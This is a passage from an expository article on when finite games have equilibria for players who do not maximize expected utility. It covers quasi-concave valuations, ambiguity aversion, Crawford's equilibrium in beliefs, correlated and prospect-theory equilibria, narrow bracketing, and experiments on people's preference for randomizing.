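The numbers *U*ᵢᵢ are ordinary utilities. Each *U*ᵢⱼ is the amount added to or subtracted from the average utility of outcomes *i* and *j* when the two are equally likely. To reproduce Allais's reversal, La Mura sets the utilities of 4,000 dollars, 3,000 dollars and nothing at 13, 10 and 0, and sets *U*ᵢⱼ at −1 for either prize paired with nothing. A sure 3,000 dollars is then worth 10, more than the 9.6 for an 80 percent chance of 4,000, but a 25 percent chance of 3,000 is worth 1.63, less than the 1.8 for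 a 20 percent chance of 4,000.

La Mura concludes that every finite game still has an equilibrium, because the valuation remains linear in a player's subjective beliefs. His conclusion holds if the player values each pure strategy separately and averages the results, as in action-by-action evaluation. If the player values whole lotteries, whether it holds depends on the signs of the √(*p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ) terms. The square root is concave in the probabilities, so premiums make the valuation concave and discounts make it convex.

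Crawford's game has no equilibrium when the stakes are 3,000 and 4,000 dollars, Row has the utilities and discounts from the Allais example, and Column cares about average dollars. Up and down tie for Row when Column plays left with probability 13/23, and each is then worth 4.66. Column will mix only if Row plays up with probability 4/7, but that mixture is worth 4.25 to Row, less than playing either up or down outright. These discounts also violate dominance, since they make any chance below about 2.3 percent of winning 4,000 dollars worse than no chance at all.

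### The valuations compared

The last column of the table assumes that the other players' valuations pass the test.

| Valuation of the whole lottery | Continuous? | Quasi-concave? | Equilibrium in every finite game? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, or a certainty equivalent based on it | yes | yes | yes, Nash's theorem |
| Chance of reaching a threshold | yes | yes | yes, a special case of expected utility |
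| Continuous betweenness preferences | yes | yes | yes, a mixture lies between its parts |
| Mean plus variance or standard deviation | yes | yes | yes, spread is concave in the probabilities |
| Rank-dependent, concave weights | yes | yes | yes, each weighted step is concave |
| Mean minus variance or standard deviation | yes | no | no, Row refuses to mix in Crawford's game |
| Rank-dependent, strictly convex weights | yes | no | no, for the same reason |
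| Conditional value at risk | yes | no | no, Row again prefers a pure strategy |
| Cumulative prospect theory, typical weights | yes | no | no, Row's best reply jumps past one half |
| Projective expected utility with discounts | yes | no | no, mixing adds to the discounts |
| Amount obtained with at least 95 percent probability | no | yes | no, a slight change in probability can remove the guarantee |
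| Average of best and worst payoff | no | yes | no, a tiny chance counts in full |
| Best possible payoff | no | yes | yes, using every strategy is always a best reply |

### When players don't know the probabilities

So far, the players have known the probabilities they face. When people do not know the probabilities, economists call this ambiguity. In a classic example by Daniel Ellsberg, a box holds 300 balls, 100 red and the rest green or blue in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on green, but would also rather bet *against* red than against green. No single set of probabilities fits both choices, since the first implies that green is less likely than red and the second implies that it is more likely.

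Someone who judges each bet by its lowest expected payoff over all the possible proportions would make both choices. A bet on red wins with probability 1/3, while a bet on green can't win if there are no green balls. A bet against red wins with probability 2/3, while a bet against green might win with probability only 1/3.

Azrieli and Teper (2009), in *Uncertainty aversion and equilibrium existence in games with incomplete information*, study games whose payoffs depend on an unknown state of nature, such as the strength of demand in a market. For each state, a player averages the payoffs over everyone's randomizing, including their own, and the valuation turns the resulting list of averages into a number. The valuation must be continuous, and a list that is better in every state must be worth more. Under these assumptions, they prove that every game of this kind has an equilibrium if and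 only if every player's valuation is quasi-concave.

Quasi-concavity has a different meaning here, because mixing two strategies now averages their payoffs state by state, as owning half of each of two assets does. In an example by the economist Rothe, one option pays 10 in one state and 6 in another, while a second pays 0 and 4. An equal mix pays 5 in both states. Quasi-concavity here means a preference for hedging, and economists call it uncertainty aversion.

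A game between two optimists shows what can go wrong without it. There are two states, and each player values a list at its highest number. Row gets 1 from (up, left) in state 1 and from (down, right) in state 2. Column gets 1 from (down, left) in state 1 and from (up, right) in state 2. All other payoffs are 0.

If Column tosses a fair coin, up gives Row an average of ½ in state 1 and 0 in state 2. An optimist values up at the higher number, ½, and down is also worth ½. If Row tosses a fair coin too, the average is ¼ in both states, so the mixture is worth only ¼. Neither optimist ever mixes, and the pure best replies form a cycle, so there is no equilibrium. If both players instead valued a list at its lowest number, the two fair coins would be an equilibrium, because the mixture would still be worth ¼ while up or down alone would be worth 0.

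### Is quasi-concavity necessary?

If every player's valuation is continuous and quasi-concave, an equilibrium exists by the usual fixed-point argument. The more unusual half of Azrieli and Teper's theorem is that quasi-concavity is also necessary. For any valuation that lacks it, they construct a game without an equilibrium.

If a continuous valuation isn't quasi-concave, some mixture is worse than both of its parts. If we move from that mixture toward each part until the value first reaches that of the worse part, we get two equally good lists of payoffs, *f* and *g*, with everything strictly between them worse. Row receives these payoffs in the following game, where δ is a small number and Column's payoff comes second.

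| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays up | (1 − δ)*f* + δ*g*, 1 | *f*, 0 |
| Row plays down | *g*, 0 | (1 − δ)*g* + δ*f*, 1 |

If Row plays up with probability one half, the result is close to an even mixture of *f* and *g*, whatever Column does. Always playing down gives something close to *g*. If δ is small enough, always playing down is better by continuity, so playing up with probability one half is never a best reply. Column is willing to mix only if Row plays up with probability exactly one half, so in any equilibrium Column plays a pure strategy.

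If Column plays left, Row's only best reply is down, which gives *g*, because anything else gives a result strictly between *f* and *g*. Column's best reply to down is right. Row's only best reply to right is up, which gives *f*, and Column's best reply to up is left. The game therefore has no equilibrium.

For an optimist, *f* could pay 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, and *g* could pay the reverse. With δ = 0.1, the even mixture is worth at most 0.55 and always playing down is worth at least 0.9.

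Azrieli and Teper also study players whose valuations never prevent an equilibrium. They show that if adding a sure amount to every payoff adds that amount to the value, such a player's valuation must be concave. If multiplying every payoff by a positive number also multiplies the value by that number, the value must be the lowest expected payoff over some set of probability distributions.

For lotteries, Fiat and Papadimitriou proved in 2010 that concave valuations guarantee an equilibrium. They left open how close one could come to a converse. Concavity is not necessary, because an increasing transformation of a valuation can remove it without affecting any equilibrium. But quasi-concavity is necessary for continuous valuations, as one addition to the game above shows.

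Suppose two lotteries *f* and *g* are equally good but every mixture of them is worse. Row's entries are then lotteries, but the cells of a finite game must contain fixed payoffs. Two additional players who care only about their average payoff can supply the randomness. One picks a segment of a wheel and the other tries to guess it. A correct guess of segment *i* wins 1/*π*ᵢ from the player who picked it, where the *π*ᵢ are positive and add up to 1. In the only equilibrium between these two players, both choose each segment *i* with probability *π*ᵢ.

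Now let the chosen segment determine what Row gets in each cell. With suitable numbers *π*ᵢ, up and down give Row the lotteries in the table, and the argument applies unchanged. So a single player with a continuous valuation that isn't quasi-concave can prevent an equilibrium from existing, even if everyone else maximizes expected utility.

This game has four players, and the argument does not establish whether two are always enough or how common such games are. Fiat and Papadimitriou's theorem on strictly convex valuations is stronger on the second point, because it covers almost all games.

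### Pessimism about lotteries and about states

Another way to model ambiguity is to give each event a weight, where the weights need not add up like probabilities. In Ellsberg's box, red could have a weight of 1/3, green and blue a weight of 0 each, and "green or blue" a weight of 2/3. David Schmeidler's Choquet expected utility uses such weights to value payoffs in steps, as rank-dependent utility does. Wakker (1996) notes that when the probabilities are known and the player respects dominance, the weight of an event is a function of its probability, so the two theories coincide.

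Yet pessimism has opposite effects on existence in the two settings. Suppose the weights on events are convex, meaning that the weight of the union of two events plus the weight of their overlap is at least the sum of the two events' weights. The player then values a list of payoffs at its lowest average over a set of probabilities. Such a player is averse to uncertainty, so by Azrieli and Teper's theorem an equilibrium always exists among such players. Azrieli and Teper also show that if the weights are not convex, some game has no equilibrium. But a pessimist who applies a convex weighting function to whole lotteries dislikes mixing, and can prevent an equilibrium.

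In Crawford's game with *w*(*p*) = *p*², there is no equilibrium when Row evaluates the whole lottery. If Row instead averages over their own coin and applies the weights only to Column's choice, playing up with probability 2/3 guarantees Row an average payoff of 2/3. This is a best reply whenever Column plays left with a probability between 0.42 and 0.82, and each of these probabilities gives an equilibrium.

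Rothe applies the idea to doubts about the other player's rationality. Each player believes that the opponent is rational with probability 1 − *ε*, has no idea what an irrational opponent would do, and so assumes the worst in that case. The player values a strategy at (1 − *ε*) times its ordinary average payoff plus *ε* times the lowest average payoff that any strategy of the opponent could cause. Both parts are concave in the player's own probabilities, so an equilibrium exists for every *ε*. In a zero-sum game, these equilibria are the same as Nash's.

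### Preferences without a valuation

Some preferences cannot be represented by any continuous valuation. Lexicographic preferences, for example, rank lotteries by one criterion and use another only to break ties. Peter Fishburn showed in 1972 that finite games between players with such preferences can lack an equilibrium.

For example, a thief decides whether to visit a shop, and its owner decides whether to lock up. The thief gains 1 by visiting an unlocked shop, loses 1 by visiting a locked one and gets 0 by staying home. The owner wants above all to reduce the probability of a theft, and cares about the trouble of locking up only when two options are equally safe.

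If there is any chance of a visit, the owner locks up, so the thief stays at home. But if the thief is certain to stay at home, the owner doesn't lock up, so the thief visits. There is therefore no equilibrium. The owner's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence but not continuity, so the first three conditions alone don't guarantee an equilibrium. If the owner instead considered a theft *D* times as bad as locking up, there would be an equilibrium in which the owner locks up half the time and the thief visits with probability 1/*D*. This probability approaches zero as *D* grows, but if it were zero, the owner would have no reason to lock up.

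Intransitive preferences are less of a threat to equilibrium. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no utility function can represent their preferences. But Fishburn and Robert Rosenthal proved in 1986 that finite games still have equilibria if the strength of each player's preference for lottery L over lottery M is given by a function φ(L, M) that is linear in each lottery and changes sign when L and M are exchanged.

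Von Neumann's minimax theorem explains why such a player has a best reply. With the other players' strategies fixed, suppose that two copies of the player each name a strategy, and that one pays the other according to φ. This is a symmetric zero-sum game, so its value is zero, and some mixed strategy is at least as good as every alternative in a direct comparison. For the player with cyclic preferences over A, B and C, all equally strong, this strategy mixes the three equally. The best replies are the solutions to a finite list of linear inequalities, one for each pure alternative, so they form a convex set. The best-reply correspondence has a closed graph because φ is continuous, so Kakutani's theorem gives an equilibrium.

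Wayne Shafer and Hugo Sonnenschein had proved a more general theorem in 1975, which does not require preferences to be transitive or complete. Each player's preferences must be continuous, and no option may be a mixture of options that the player strictly prefers to it. When a continuous valuation represents the preferences, the condition on mixtures is equivalent to the valuation being quasi-concave.

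## What can take the place of a missing equilibrium?

In Crawford's game with *r* = 2, Column will mix only if Row plays up with probability 2/3, and Row never does that if he subtracts a quarter of the variance. Economists and computer scientists have proposed several weaker kinds of equilibrium for such games. In Crawford's own proposal, Column expects Row to play up with probability 2/3, even though Row does not mix that way.

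### Equilibrium in beliefs

Crawford defines an equilibrium in beliefs as a pair of probability distributions, one for Column's belief about Row's choice and one for Row's belief about Column's. Each belief may give weight only to the other player's best replies, given that player's own belief. The beliefs can be mixed even when both players choose pure strategies and know their own choices.

In the worked example, Column believes that Row plays up with probability 2/3, and Row believes that Column plays left with probability 0.607. Given Row's belief, up and down are both best replies, each worth 0.547, so Column's belief gives weight only to best replies. Given Column's belief, Column expects to lose 2/3 with either strategy, so Row's belief also gives weight only to best replies. Row can simply play up, so the penalty for mixing never arises.

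If Column also dislikes mixing and subtracts a quarter of the variance, Column is indifferent between left and right when up has probability 0.717, and this becomes Column's belief. Row's belief stays at 0.607 because it depends only on what makes Row indifferent.

Action-by-action evaluation gives these same numbers for players who dislike mixing, but the results differ for players who like it. The Even who enjoys risk and can pass for a sure 0.5 has only mixed best replies, all of which pass with probability one half. Odd must therefore believe that Even passes with probability one half, and Even actually randomizes. Action-by-action evaluation would allow any probability of passing in this game.

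### Why one always exists

We can change a player's preferences just enough to make them quasi-concave. For every number *v*, we take all the player's strategies that are worth at least *v*, given what the other player does, and count every mixture of them as worth at least *v* too. The result is the quasi-concave hull of the original preferences. In the worked example, when left has probability 0.607, up and down are each worth 0.547 to Row, and the hull raises every mixture of them to that value.

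Crawford proves that a pair of beliefs is an equilibrium in beliefs exactly when, read as a pair of strategies, it is a Nash equilibrium of the game with these new preferences. To see why, let *M* be the most that Row can get against a given strategy of Column's. No strategy is worth more than *M* in the original game, so none is worth more than *M* under the hull. Row's best replies in the new game are therefore the strategies worth exactly *M* under the hull. These are the mixtures of Row's original best replies, so the two definitions of equilibrium impose the same condition.

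It follows that a finite game has an equilibrium in beliefs whenever the players' valuations are continuous. Crawford shows that the hull is also continuous and then applies Debreu's theorem to the new game. We can also apply Kakutani's theorem directly to the map that sends each pair of beliefs to the set of all mixtures of best replies. This set is nonempty and convex, so we only need to show that the map has a closed graph. If a player has *k* pure strategies, then by Carathéodory's theorem we can write any mixture of best replies as a mixture of at most *k* of them. Suppose a sequence of beliefs converges, and so does a sequence of mixtures of best replies to them. By compactness, we can pick a subsequence along which the *k* best replies and their weights also converge. By continuity, a limit of best replies is a best reply, so the limit of the mixtures is again a mixture of best replies.

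If the players' preferences are quasi-concave, taking the convex hull of their best replies changes nothing, and equilibrium in beliefs is the same as Nash equilibrium. This includes every game between expected-utility maximizers. Without quasi-concavity, a Nash equilibrium is still an equilibrium in beliefs, because a single best reply counts as a mixture of best replies, but an equilibrium in beliefs need not be a Nash equilibrium.

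Crawford also asks whether the new concept responds to changes in a game as the old one does. Suppose that Row's prize for (down, right) rises from 2 to 3 while Column's payment stays at 2. If Row cared only about the average payoff, Column's probability of left would rise from 2/3 to 3/4, and Row's probabilities would not change. If Row instead subtracts a quarter of the variance from the average, the belief that Column plays left rises from 0.607 to 0.634, and Column's belief about Row again does not change. Crawford finds this similarity in general for players who dislike mixing. For players who like mixing, a change in payoffs can move the equilibrium in the opposite direction from the one that expected utility predicts.

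### Beliefs without actions

An equilibrium in beliefs does little to predict what players do. In the example, Row may play up or down and Column may play left or right, so all four outcomes are consistent with the equilibrium. Crawford accepts that the model does not determine which best reply a player picks.

The 2/3 comes from Column's payoffs, and nothing in Row's situation makes up twice as likely as down, either. If Column believed that Row would play up with probability 0.6, Column would lose 0.6 on average by playing left and 0.8 by playing right, so Column would certainly play left. Row would see this and certainly play up, so the belief of 0.6 would be wrong.

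Ordinary mixed equilibria have the same weakness, as in matching pennies. Crawford's equilibrium in beliefs at least avoids the common objection that "businessmen don't randomize", because players randomize only if they prefer to. It also drops the requirement, which Crawford finds counterintuitive, that players be as uncertain about their own choice as their opponents are.

The concept requires a lot of shared knowledge. Row must know what Column believes, Column must know that Row knows it, and so on. Strangers who meet only once have no obvious way to agree on 2/3. The idea is more convincing if Column meets many different Rows, two thirds of whom always play up. Column's belief is then about the share of Rows who play up, which Column can learn from experience, and no individual Row randomizes.

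### Recommendations from an outside device

Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium in 1974. An outside device draws a combination of actions from a known distribution and privately recommends to each player their own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying, given what the recommendation reveals about the others' actions. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' actions are drawn independently.

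Correlated equilibrium has strong justifications when players maximize expected utility. *Correlated Perfect Equilibrium* (2025) lists two: the concept describes the behavior of rational players who start from the same prior beliefs, and it rules out sets of bets that would let an outside observer profit from the players as a group. A correlated equilibrium is also much easier to compute than a Nash equilibrium.

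Brautbar and colleagues extend the definition of correlated equilibrium to other valuations by requiring every recommended action to be at least as good as every other strategy, pure or mixed. They prove that such an equilibrium always exists if each player's valuation is convex, as it is for their mean–variance players.

The proof changes the game so that every player evaluates strategies action by action, which guarantees a Nash equilibrium. The device then draws each player's action independently from the equilibrium strategies. Any action it might recommend to Row is at least as good as Row's other pure strategies and therefore, by convexity, at least as good as any mixture. Because the draws are independent, Row learns nothing new about Column from the recommendation, and so follows it.

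In Crawford's game, the device recommends up with probability 2/3 and left with probability 0.607. It helps even though the actions are uncorrelated, because it weakens the condition on Row's preferences. In a Nash equilibrium, Row must like the mixture at least as much as any single action, whereas with the device Row need only like each recommended action at least as much as the alternatives. Brautbar and colleagues explain that the "variance lies elsewhere", with the third party that does the randomizing.

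The timing matters more than the third party, though, and Row's own private coin toss would work just as well. If Row had to promise to obey the device before hearing its recommendation, Row would do 0.002 better by refusing and playing up.

Correlating the drivers' instructions can also raise their average payoffs and reduce the variance. In the game of chicken described earlier, suppose that each driver subtracts about 0.04 times the variance from the average payoff. If the device draws each driver's instruction independently, there is an equilibrium in which it tells each driver to dare with probability 1/4. Brautbar and colleagues compare this with a device that tells both drivers to swerve with probability 3/5, only the first to dare with probability 1/5, and only the second to dare with probability 1/5. Drivers who hear "dare" know that the other is swerving. Drivers who hear "swerve"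 think that the other swerves with probability 3/4, which makes daring and swerving equally good, so they obey. The drivers never crash, each one's average payoff rises from 5.06 to 5.4, and the variance falls from 4.56 to 3.04.

For convex valuations, every equilibrium in beliefs gives a correlated equilibrium, but some correlated equilibria do not arise this way. Brautbar and colleagues suspect that a computer could find a correlated equilibrium in polynomial time. Their existence proof does not provide a method for doing so, because it starts from a Nash equilibrium of the altered game.

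### Where the device fails

When players like mixing, there may be no correlated equilibrium in which a device recommends a single action to each player. In the earlier game where Even can pass, Even can get a value of 0.53 whatever Odd does, by passing half the time and otherwise showing heads or tails with equal probability. Even will therefore never obey a recommendation to pass, which is worth 0.5. Even will obey "heads" only if Odd is then more likely to show heads than tails, and "tails" only if Odd is then more likely to show tails. But then Odd loses on average and would do better to ignore the device and toss a fair coin. So the game has no correlated equilibrium of this kind, although it has a Nash equilibrium.

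Valuations that jump are a more serious problem, because they can eliminate Nash equilibria as well as correlated ones. One of Fiat and Papadimitriou's valuations is the average of the best and worst possible payoffs. Suppose Column uses it in Crawford's game with *r* = 2, while Row cares about the expected payoff. As before, Column prefers left if there is any chance that Row plays down, so Column will follow a recommendation to play right only if it is certain that Row plays up.

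So the device can never recommend down and right together. If it recommends down, Row knows that Column is playing left and switches to up to win 1 instead of nothing, so the device cannot recommend down at all. But if Row always plays up, Column always plays right, and Row would rather play down. Therefore, no distribution over the four outcomes is a correlated equilibrium. The game has no equilibrium in beliefs either, which is consistent with Crawford's theorem because the theorem assumes continuity.

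### Four kinds of equilibrium under prospect theory

Players who follow cumulative prospect theory like some mixtures and dislike others, so both their ability to randomize and what the others believe matter. In *Black-Box Strategies and Equilibrium for Games with Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Players*, Soham Phade and Venkat Anantharam treat these two issues separately. They call a randomized strategy a black-box strategy if a device or a trusted party carries it out without consulting the player again.

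In their example of why a player might want a box, Alice prefers a 34 percent chance of 20,000 dollars to a 17 percent chance of 30,000 dollars. She likes a mixture even better, with a one in seventeen chance of playing the second gamble and the first gamble otherwise, because it gives her a 1 percent chance of 30,000 dollars and she exaggerates that chance. But if she made the random draw herself and it selected the second gamble, she would switch back to the first, so she needs the box to hold her to the plan.

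There are four kinds of equilibrium, depending on whether the players choose pure actions or black-box strategies and whether the others know the choice exactly or have only a mixed belief about it. The last column of the table applies them to the two-by-two game from the previous section in which Row has typical prospect-theory weights and Column maximizes the average.

| Kind of equilibrium | A player chooses | The others have | Always exists? | In the example |
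|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure Nash | a pure action | exact knowledge | no | none |
| Mixed action | a pure action | a mixed belief | yes | up ½, right 0.38 |
| Black-box | a black-box strategy | exact knowledge | no | none |
| Mixed black-box | a black-box strategy | a mixed belief | yes | up ½, right 0.34 |

Keskin proved that equilibria in mixed actions exist in *Equilibrium Notions for Agents with Cumulative Prospect Theory Preferences* (2016). Phade and Anantharam prove that mixed black-box equilibria exist by applying Kakutani's theorem to mixtures of best replies. A mixed black-box equilibrium is Crawford's equilibrium in beliefs, extended to any number of players.

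The two kinds of equilibrium that always exist give different predictions. Without black boxes, right has probability 0.38 in equilibrium, and always playing up and always playing down are equally good for Row. Row would rather play down with a tiny chance of up, so this is no longer an equilibrium once black boxes are available. With black boxes, right has probability 0.34 in equilibrium, and Row's two best replies are to play up for certain and to use a box that plays up 0.4 percent of the time. Column's belief that Row plays up with probability one half comes from giving these replies almost equal weight. Phade and Anantharam construct games showing that neither kind of equilibrium is a special case of the other.

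Keskin also defined a correlated equilibrium for prospect-theory players. Phade and Anantharam (2018), in *Learning in Games with Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Preferences*, show that learning can also lead to other patterns of play. In their model, players meet repeatedly, forecast each other's moves and play a best reply to the forecast. The forecasts are calibrated, which means that moves given a 30 percent probability happen 30 percent of the time. If the players maximize expected utility, the long-run frequencies of play approach the set of correlated equilibria.

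Prospect-theory players can end up outside Keskin's set. A player might choose the same action under two different forecasts even though it would be a bad choice under the average of the two, and an observer who records only the actions sees that average.

### More pure strategies

A game with a pure equilibrium poses no problem for players who dislike mixing. In 1999, Chen and Neilson gave conditions under which a game must have one even if its players do not maximize expected utility. The players' preferences must be quasi-convex, so that they lose nothing by choosing a pure strategy. As Fiat and Papadimitriou point out, the theorem also requires a compact set of pure strategies. Compactness alone is not enough, since matching pennies has a finite, and therefore compact, set of pure strategies but no pure equilibrium. Theorems of this type also need strategies that lie between the others,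 as prices do.

In some situations the players can supply these strategies themselves. Suppose that in Crawford's game each player can divide a stake between the two options. Row puts a share *x* on up, Column puts a share *y* on left, and Column pays *xy* + 2(1 − *x*)(1 − *y*) for certain. If both shares are 2/3, the payment is 2/3, and neither player can change it alone. These shares form a pure equilibrium without risk, so the players' attitudes to risk are irrelevant. But dividing the stake changes the game, and many choices, such as which way a goalkeeper dives, are indivisible.

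### Treating separate games separately

The proposals so far start from a valuation and look for a suitable notion of equilibrium. *Narrow Bracketing and Risk in Games* (Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from conditions that any reasonable prediction should meet and works out which notions satisfy them. It defines a solution concept as a rule that assigns to every finite game with monetary payoffs at least one list of mixed strategies as a prediction.

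The main condition is narrow bracketing, which applies when the same people play two unrelated games at once, such as poker and chess, and receive the sum of the payoffs. If one list of strategies is a valid prediction for the first game and another is valid for the second, then playing the two lists independently must be a valid prediction for the combined game.

Two further assumptions leave only two families of predictions, Nash equilibria and logit quantal response equilibria, or selections from these. The first is that players never choose an action less often than one with a lower average payoff, and the second is that the prediction rule treats all players alike. In a logit quantal response equilibrium, the probability of each action is proportional to *e*^(*λ* × its average payoff), where *λ* measures how sharply players respond to payoffs.

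Part of the proof is short. Suppose that players never choose a sure 0 when they could have a sure 1, but that in some game a player sometimes chooses *a* although *b* pays 0.1 more on average. Let this player face eleven copies of the game together with the choice between 0 and 1. By narrow bracketing, one valid prediction is that the player treats all twelve separately, so there is some chance of choosing *a* eleven times along with the sure 1, and no chance of choosing *b* eleven times along with the sure 0. But the second plan pays 11 × 0.1 − 1 = 0.1 more on average, which contradicts the assumption. So players who never choose the sure 0 must always choose an action with the highest average payoff, as in a Nash equilibrium.

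To allow for attitudes to risk, Sandomirskiy and colleagues replace the assumption about averages with a form of dominance. If one action gives a better chance than another of exceeding any amount, players must choose it at least as often. They prove that players then value each action by a weighted average of certainty equivalents of the form

*K*ₐ = (1/*a*) log(average of *e*^(*aX*)),

where *X* is the payoff. Negative values of *a* express caution and positive values express a taste for risk. The mean is the limit as *a* approaches 0, and the worst and best payoffs are the limits at minus and plus infinity. Given these values, the players either choose only the best actions or respond to the differences in the logit way. In both cases they evaluate action by action.

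This formula covers a player who is cautious about some gambles and bold about others. Suppose Row gives equal weight to *a* = −1 and *a* = 1 in Crawford's game, and Column cares about the average. Row is then indifferent between up and down when left has probability 0.699. The probability would be 0.578 with *a* = −1 alone and 0.788 with *a* = 1 alone.

The value of two independent gambles together must equal the sum of their separate values, which rules out several familiar valuations. Conditional value at risk does not meet this requirement. If a fair coin pays 1 or 0, the worst half of cases averages 0, but with two such coins it averages ½. Mean minus a multiple of the variance meets the requirement but violates dominance when the stakes are large enough.

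Attitudes to risk disappear under a further condition that looks harmless, which is that adding an amount to a player's payoffs never changes that player's behavior if the amount depends only on the other players' choices. Let Column toss a fair coin, and let Row choose between a sure 1 and a payoff of 0 or 2 depending on Column's choice. A cautious Row takes the sure 1. If we subtract 1 from both of Row's payoffs in the case where the risky action pays 2, each action pays 1 or 0 with equal chances, and even a cautious Row has no reason to prefer either. To behave the same way in both games, Row must be indifferent in the first one too. Sandomirskiy and colleagues prove that, under this condition and the others, players respond only to their average payoffs.

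If players respond by the logit rule, an equilibrium always exists, even when their valuations are discontinuous, whereas if they choose only the best actions, one exists in every game exactly when the valuation gives no weight to the worst or best payoff. Suppose both players in Crawford's game value an action at the average of its best and worst payoffs, with the logit parameter *λ* = 2. Every action has positive probability, so up is worth ½ to Row and down 1, while left is worth −½ to Column and right −1. In equilibrium, Row plays up with probability 0.269 and Column plays left with probability 0.731.

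Narrow bracketing excludes many ordinary expected-utility maximizers, though Sandomirskiy and colleagues call it a relatively mild assumption. Someone whose utility is the square root of money is more willing to gamble at chess after winning at poker, so does not treat the two games separately. Among players who maximize the expected utility of money, Sandomirskiy and colleagues' theorem allows only those with linear or exponential utility, whose attitude to a gamble does not depend on how much money they already have.

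## Do people's preferences meet the condition, and should they?

Debreu's theorem assumes that players never rank a mixture of two lotteries below both of them. Experiments can test whether real people satisfy this condition. The condition is demanding because it must hold for every pair of lotteries. A player who violates it for only a few pairs can still leave some game without an equilibrium.

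### Ranking a mixture against its parts

The most direct test is to ask people to rank two gambles and a mixture of them, as Coombs and Huang did in *Tests of the betweenness property of expected utility* (1976). Under expected utility, the mixture can never be strictly best or strictly worst. Crawford reports that 45 percent of their observations were inconsistent with this. Of these, 59 percent fitted strict quasi-concavity, with the mixture ranked best, and 41 percent fitted strict quasi-convexity, with the mixture ranked worst. So the mixture ranked best in about 27 percent of all observations and worst in about 18 percent.

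Carelessness probably accounts for some of this. A person who ranked the three gambles at random would put the mixture first a third of the time and last a third of the time. But three later studies that Crawford cites also found strong evidence against independence, with violations split about equally between the two directions.

Camerer and Ho (1994), in *Violations of the betweenness axiom and nonlinearity in probability*, again found widespread violations, and ruled out intransitive preferences as the cause. The violations were less systematic when people saw the mixture as a two-stage gamble, because people do not reliably multiply out the probabilities. A player who tosses a coin between two strategies faces this kind of gamble. Theories in which players evaluate the whole lottery at once may therefore exaggerate how much real players like or dislike randomizing.

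### Changing one's answer on purpose

People often answer the same question differently when asked again. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) tested whether this is deliberate in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*. They gave 80 students in Los Angeles ten choices between two lotteries and repeated each choice several times, far apart and without warning. Later they asked seven of the questions three times in a row and announced the repetition. They paid for one randomly chosen answer, so a student who picked lottery A twice and lottery B once in effect chose a mixture that gives A with probability 2/3.

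When the repetitions of a question were far apart, 90 percent of the students changed their answer to at least one question, and 71 percent did so when the repetitions came in a row. They switched almost only on questions without an obviously better option, such as a choice between an even chance of 10 or 90 tokens and a safer lottery paying 32, 45, 45 or 56 tokens. Each token was worth 5 cents. When one of these questions was repeated in a row, the median student took 7 seconds over the first answer and 2 seconds over each of the others, as if carrying out a plan.

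Indifference explains little of this. The students could sometimes pay one token to have a coin choose for them, and 29 percent did so at least once. Crawford notes that someone who dislikes mixtures would pay to avoid the coin. Two coders agreed on how to classify the explanations of 52 students who switched in the consecutive questions. Of these, 41 said they had switched deliberately, and only one mentioned indifference. Most of the deliberate switchers talked about hedging or diversifying. When the stakes were ten times as high, 13 of 26 Caltech students still switched.

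Feldman and Rehbeck (2022), in *Revealing a preference for mixtures*, let 144 students choose the mixture themselves. In each of 79 tasks, a student moved a slider between two lotteries over 2, 10 and 30 dollars, and a pie chart showed the resulting chance of each prize. The students chose a strict mixture in 44.6 percent of the tasks, and 136 of them mixed at least once. An expected-utility maximizer gains nothing by mixing, and could be indifferent between the mixtures on a slider only when the two lotteries trade off the prizes at one particular rate. Yet 131 students mixed at two or more rates, and expected utility could describe the choices of only one student.

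The slider might have encouraged mixing, since it started in the middle. Feldman and Rehbeck compared the students with simulated people who only nudged the slider and others who moved it at random. All 144 students were more consistent than 95 percent of the simulated nudgers, and 141 were more consistent than 95 percent of the random movers. Still, only 14 students made choices that fit a stable preference exactly. Students who mixed with the slider also tended to switch between the same lotteries in repeated choices, but the correlations were moderate (0.42 for one pair of lotteries and 0.33 for another).

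### Taste, indecision or noise

A person may also randomize because they cannot decide. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, a survey by Agranov and Ortoleva (2022), describes an experiment that offered a choice between a sure amount and an even chance of 20 dollars or nothing. On average, participants wanted to randomize for every sure amount between 5.30 and 12 dollars. This range could reflect a taste for mixtures or an inability to compare the two options. The wording of the question also matters. When another experimenter labeled the random option "I am not sure what to choose", participants took it less than 10 percent of the time, while 53 percent of participants in a different study accepted a free coin flip.

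Adeney designed an experiment to separate the explanations. The main one was stochastic choice, in which a person's choices vary from one occasion to the next. A taste for mixtures and an inability to compare the options accounted for only a small share of the answers. But the simplest kind of noise doesn't seem to be enough to explain the behavior. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, replicated Agranov and Ortoleva's main finding and could not explain it by the difficulty of the questions or by mental load. People randomized more when striking features of the lotteries, such as the chances of the extreme payoffs, favored opposite choices.

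It matters little for Nash's theorem which of these explanations is right. A taste for mixtures meets the theorem's condition. Indecision need not rule out an equilibrium, since Shafer and Sonnenschein's theorem does not require players to be able to compare every pair of options. Players whose choices vary according to the logit rule also have an equilibrium in every finite game. A dislike of mixtures can eliminate an equilibrium, but repeated choices are a poor way to detect it. A student who gives the same answer three times may dislike mixing or may strongly prefer that lottery.

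McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, used a design that can detect both attitudes. They recruited 2,102 people online and asked questions like these:

- How large must a prize be for a 90 percent chance of it to be as good as a sure 27 dollars?
- How large must it be if you get the prize with probability 9 percent, 27 dollars with probability 90 percent, and otherwise nothing?

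The gamble in the second question is a mixture that gives the sure 27 dollars with probability 90 percent and the gamble from the first question otherwise. Suppose someone answers 40 to the first question and 35 to the second. If the prize is 37 dollars, this person prefers the sure 27 dollars to the first gamble, but prefers the mixture to both. Someone who gave the larger answer to the second question would dislike mixtures.

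Across 20 combinations of probabilities, average answers showed a robust liking for mixtures, which grew as the chance of the prize or the weight on the gamble fell. This contradicts the usual versions of several popular theories, which predict either indifference to mixtures or a dislike of them. (McGranaghan and colleagues call a liking for mixtures "quasi-convex preferences", the reverse of Crawford's usage.) But people differed widely, and the experiment covers only mixtures of a gamble with a sure amount, like Even's choice between passing and showing a coin, and not choices like Row's in Crawford's game.

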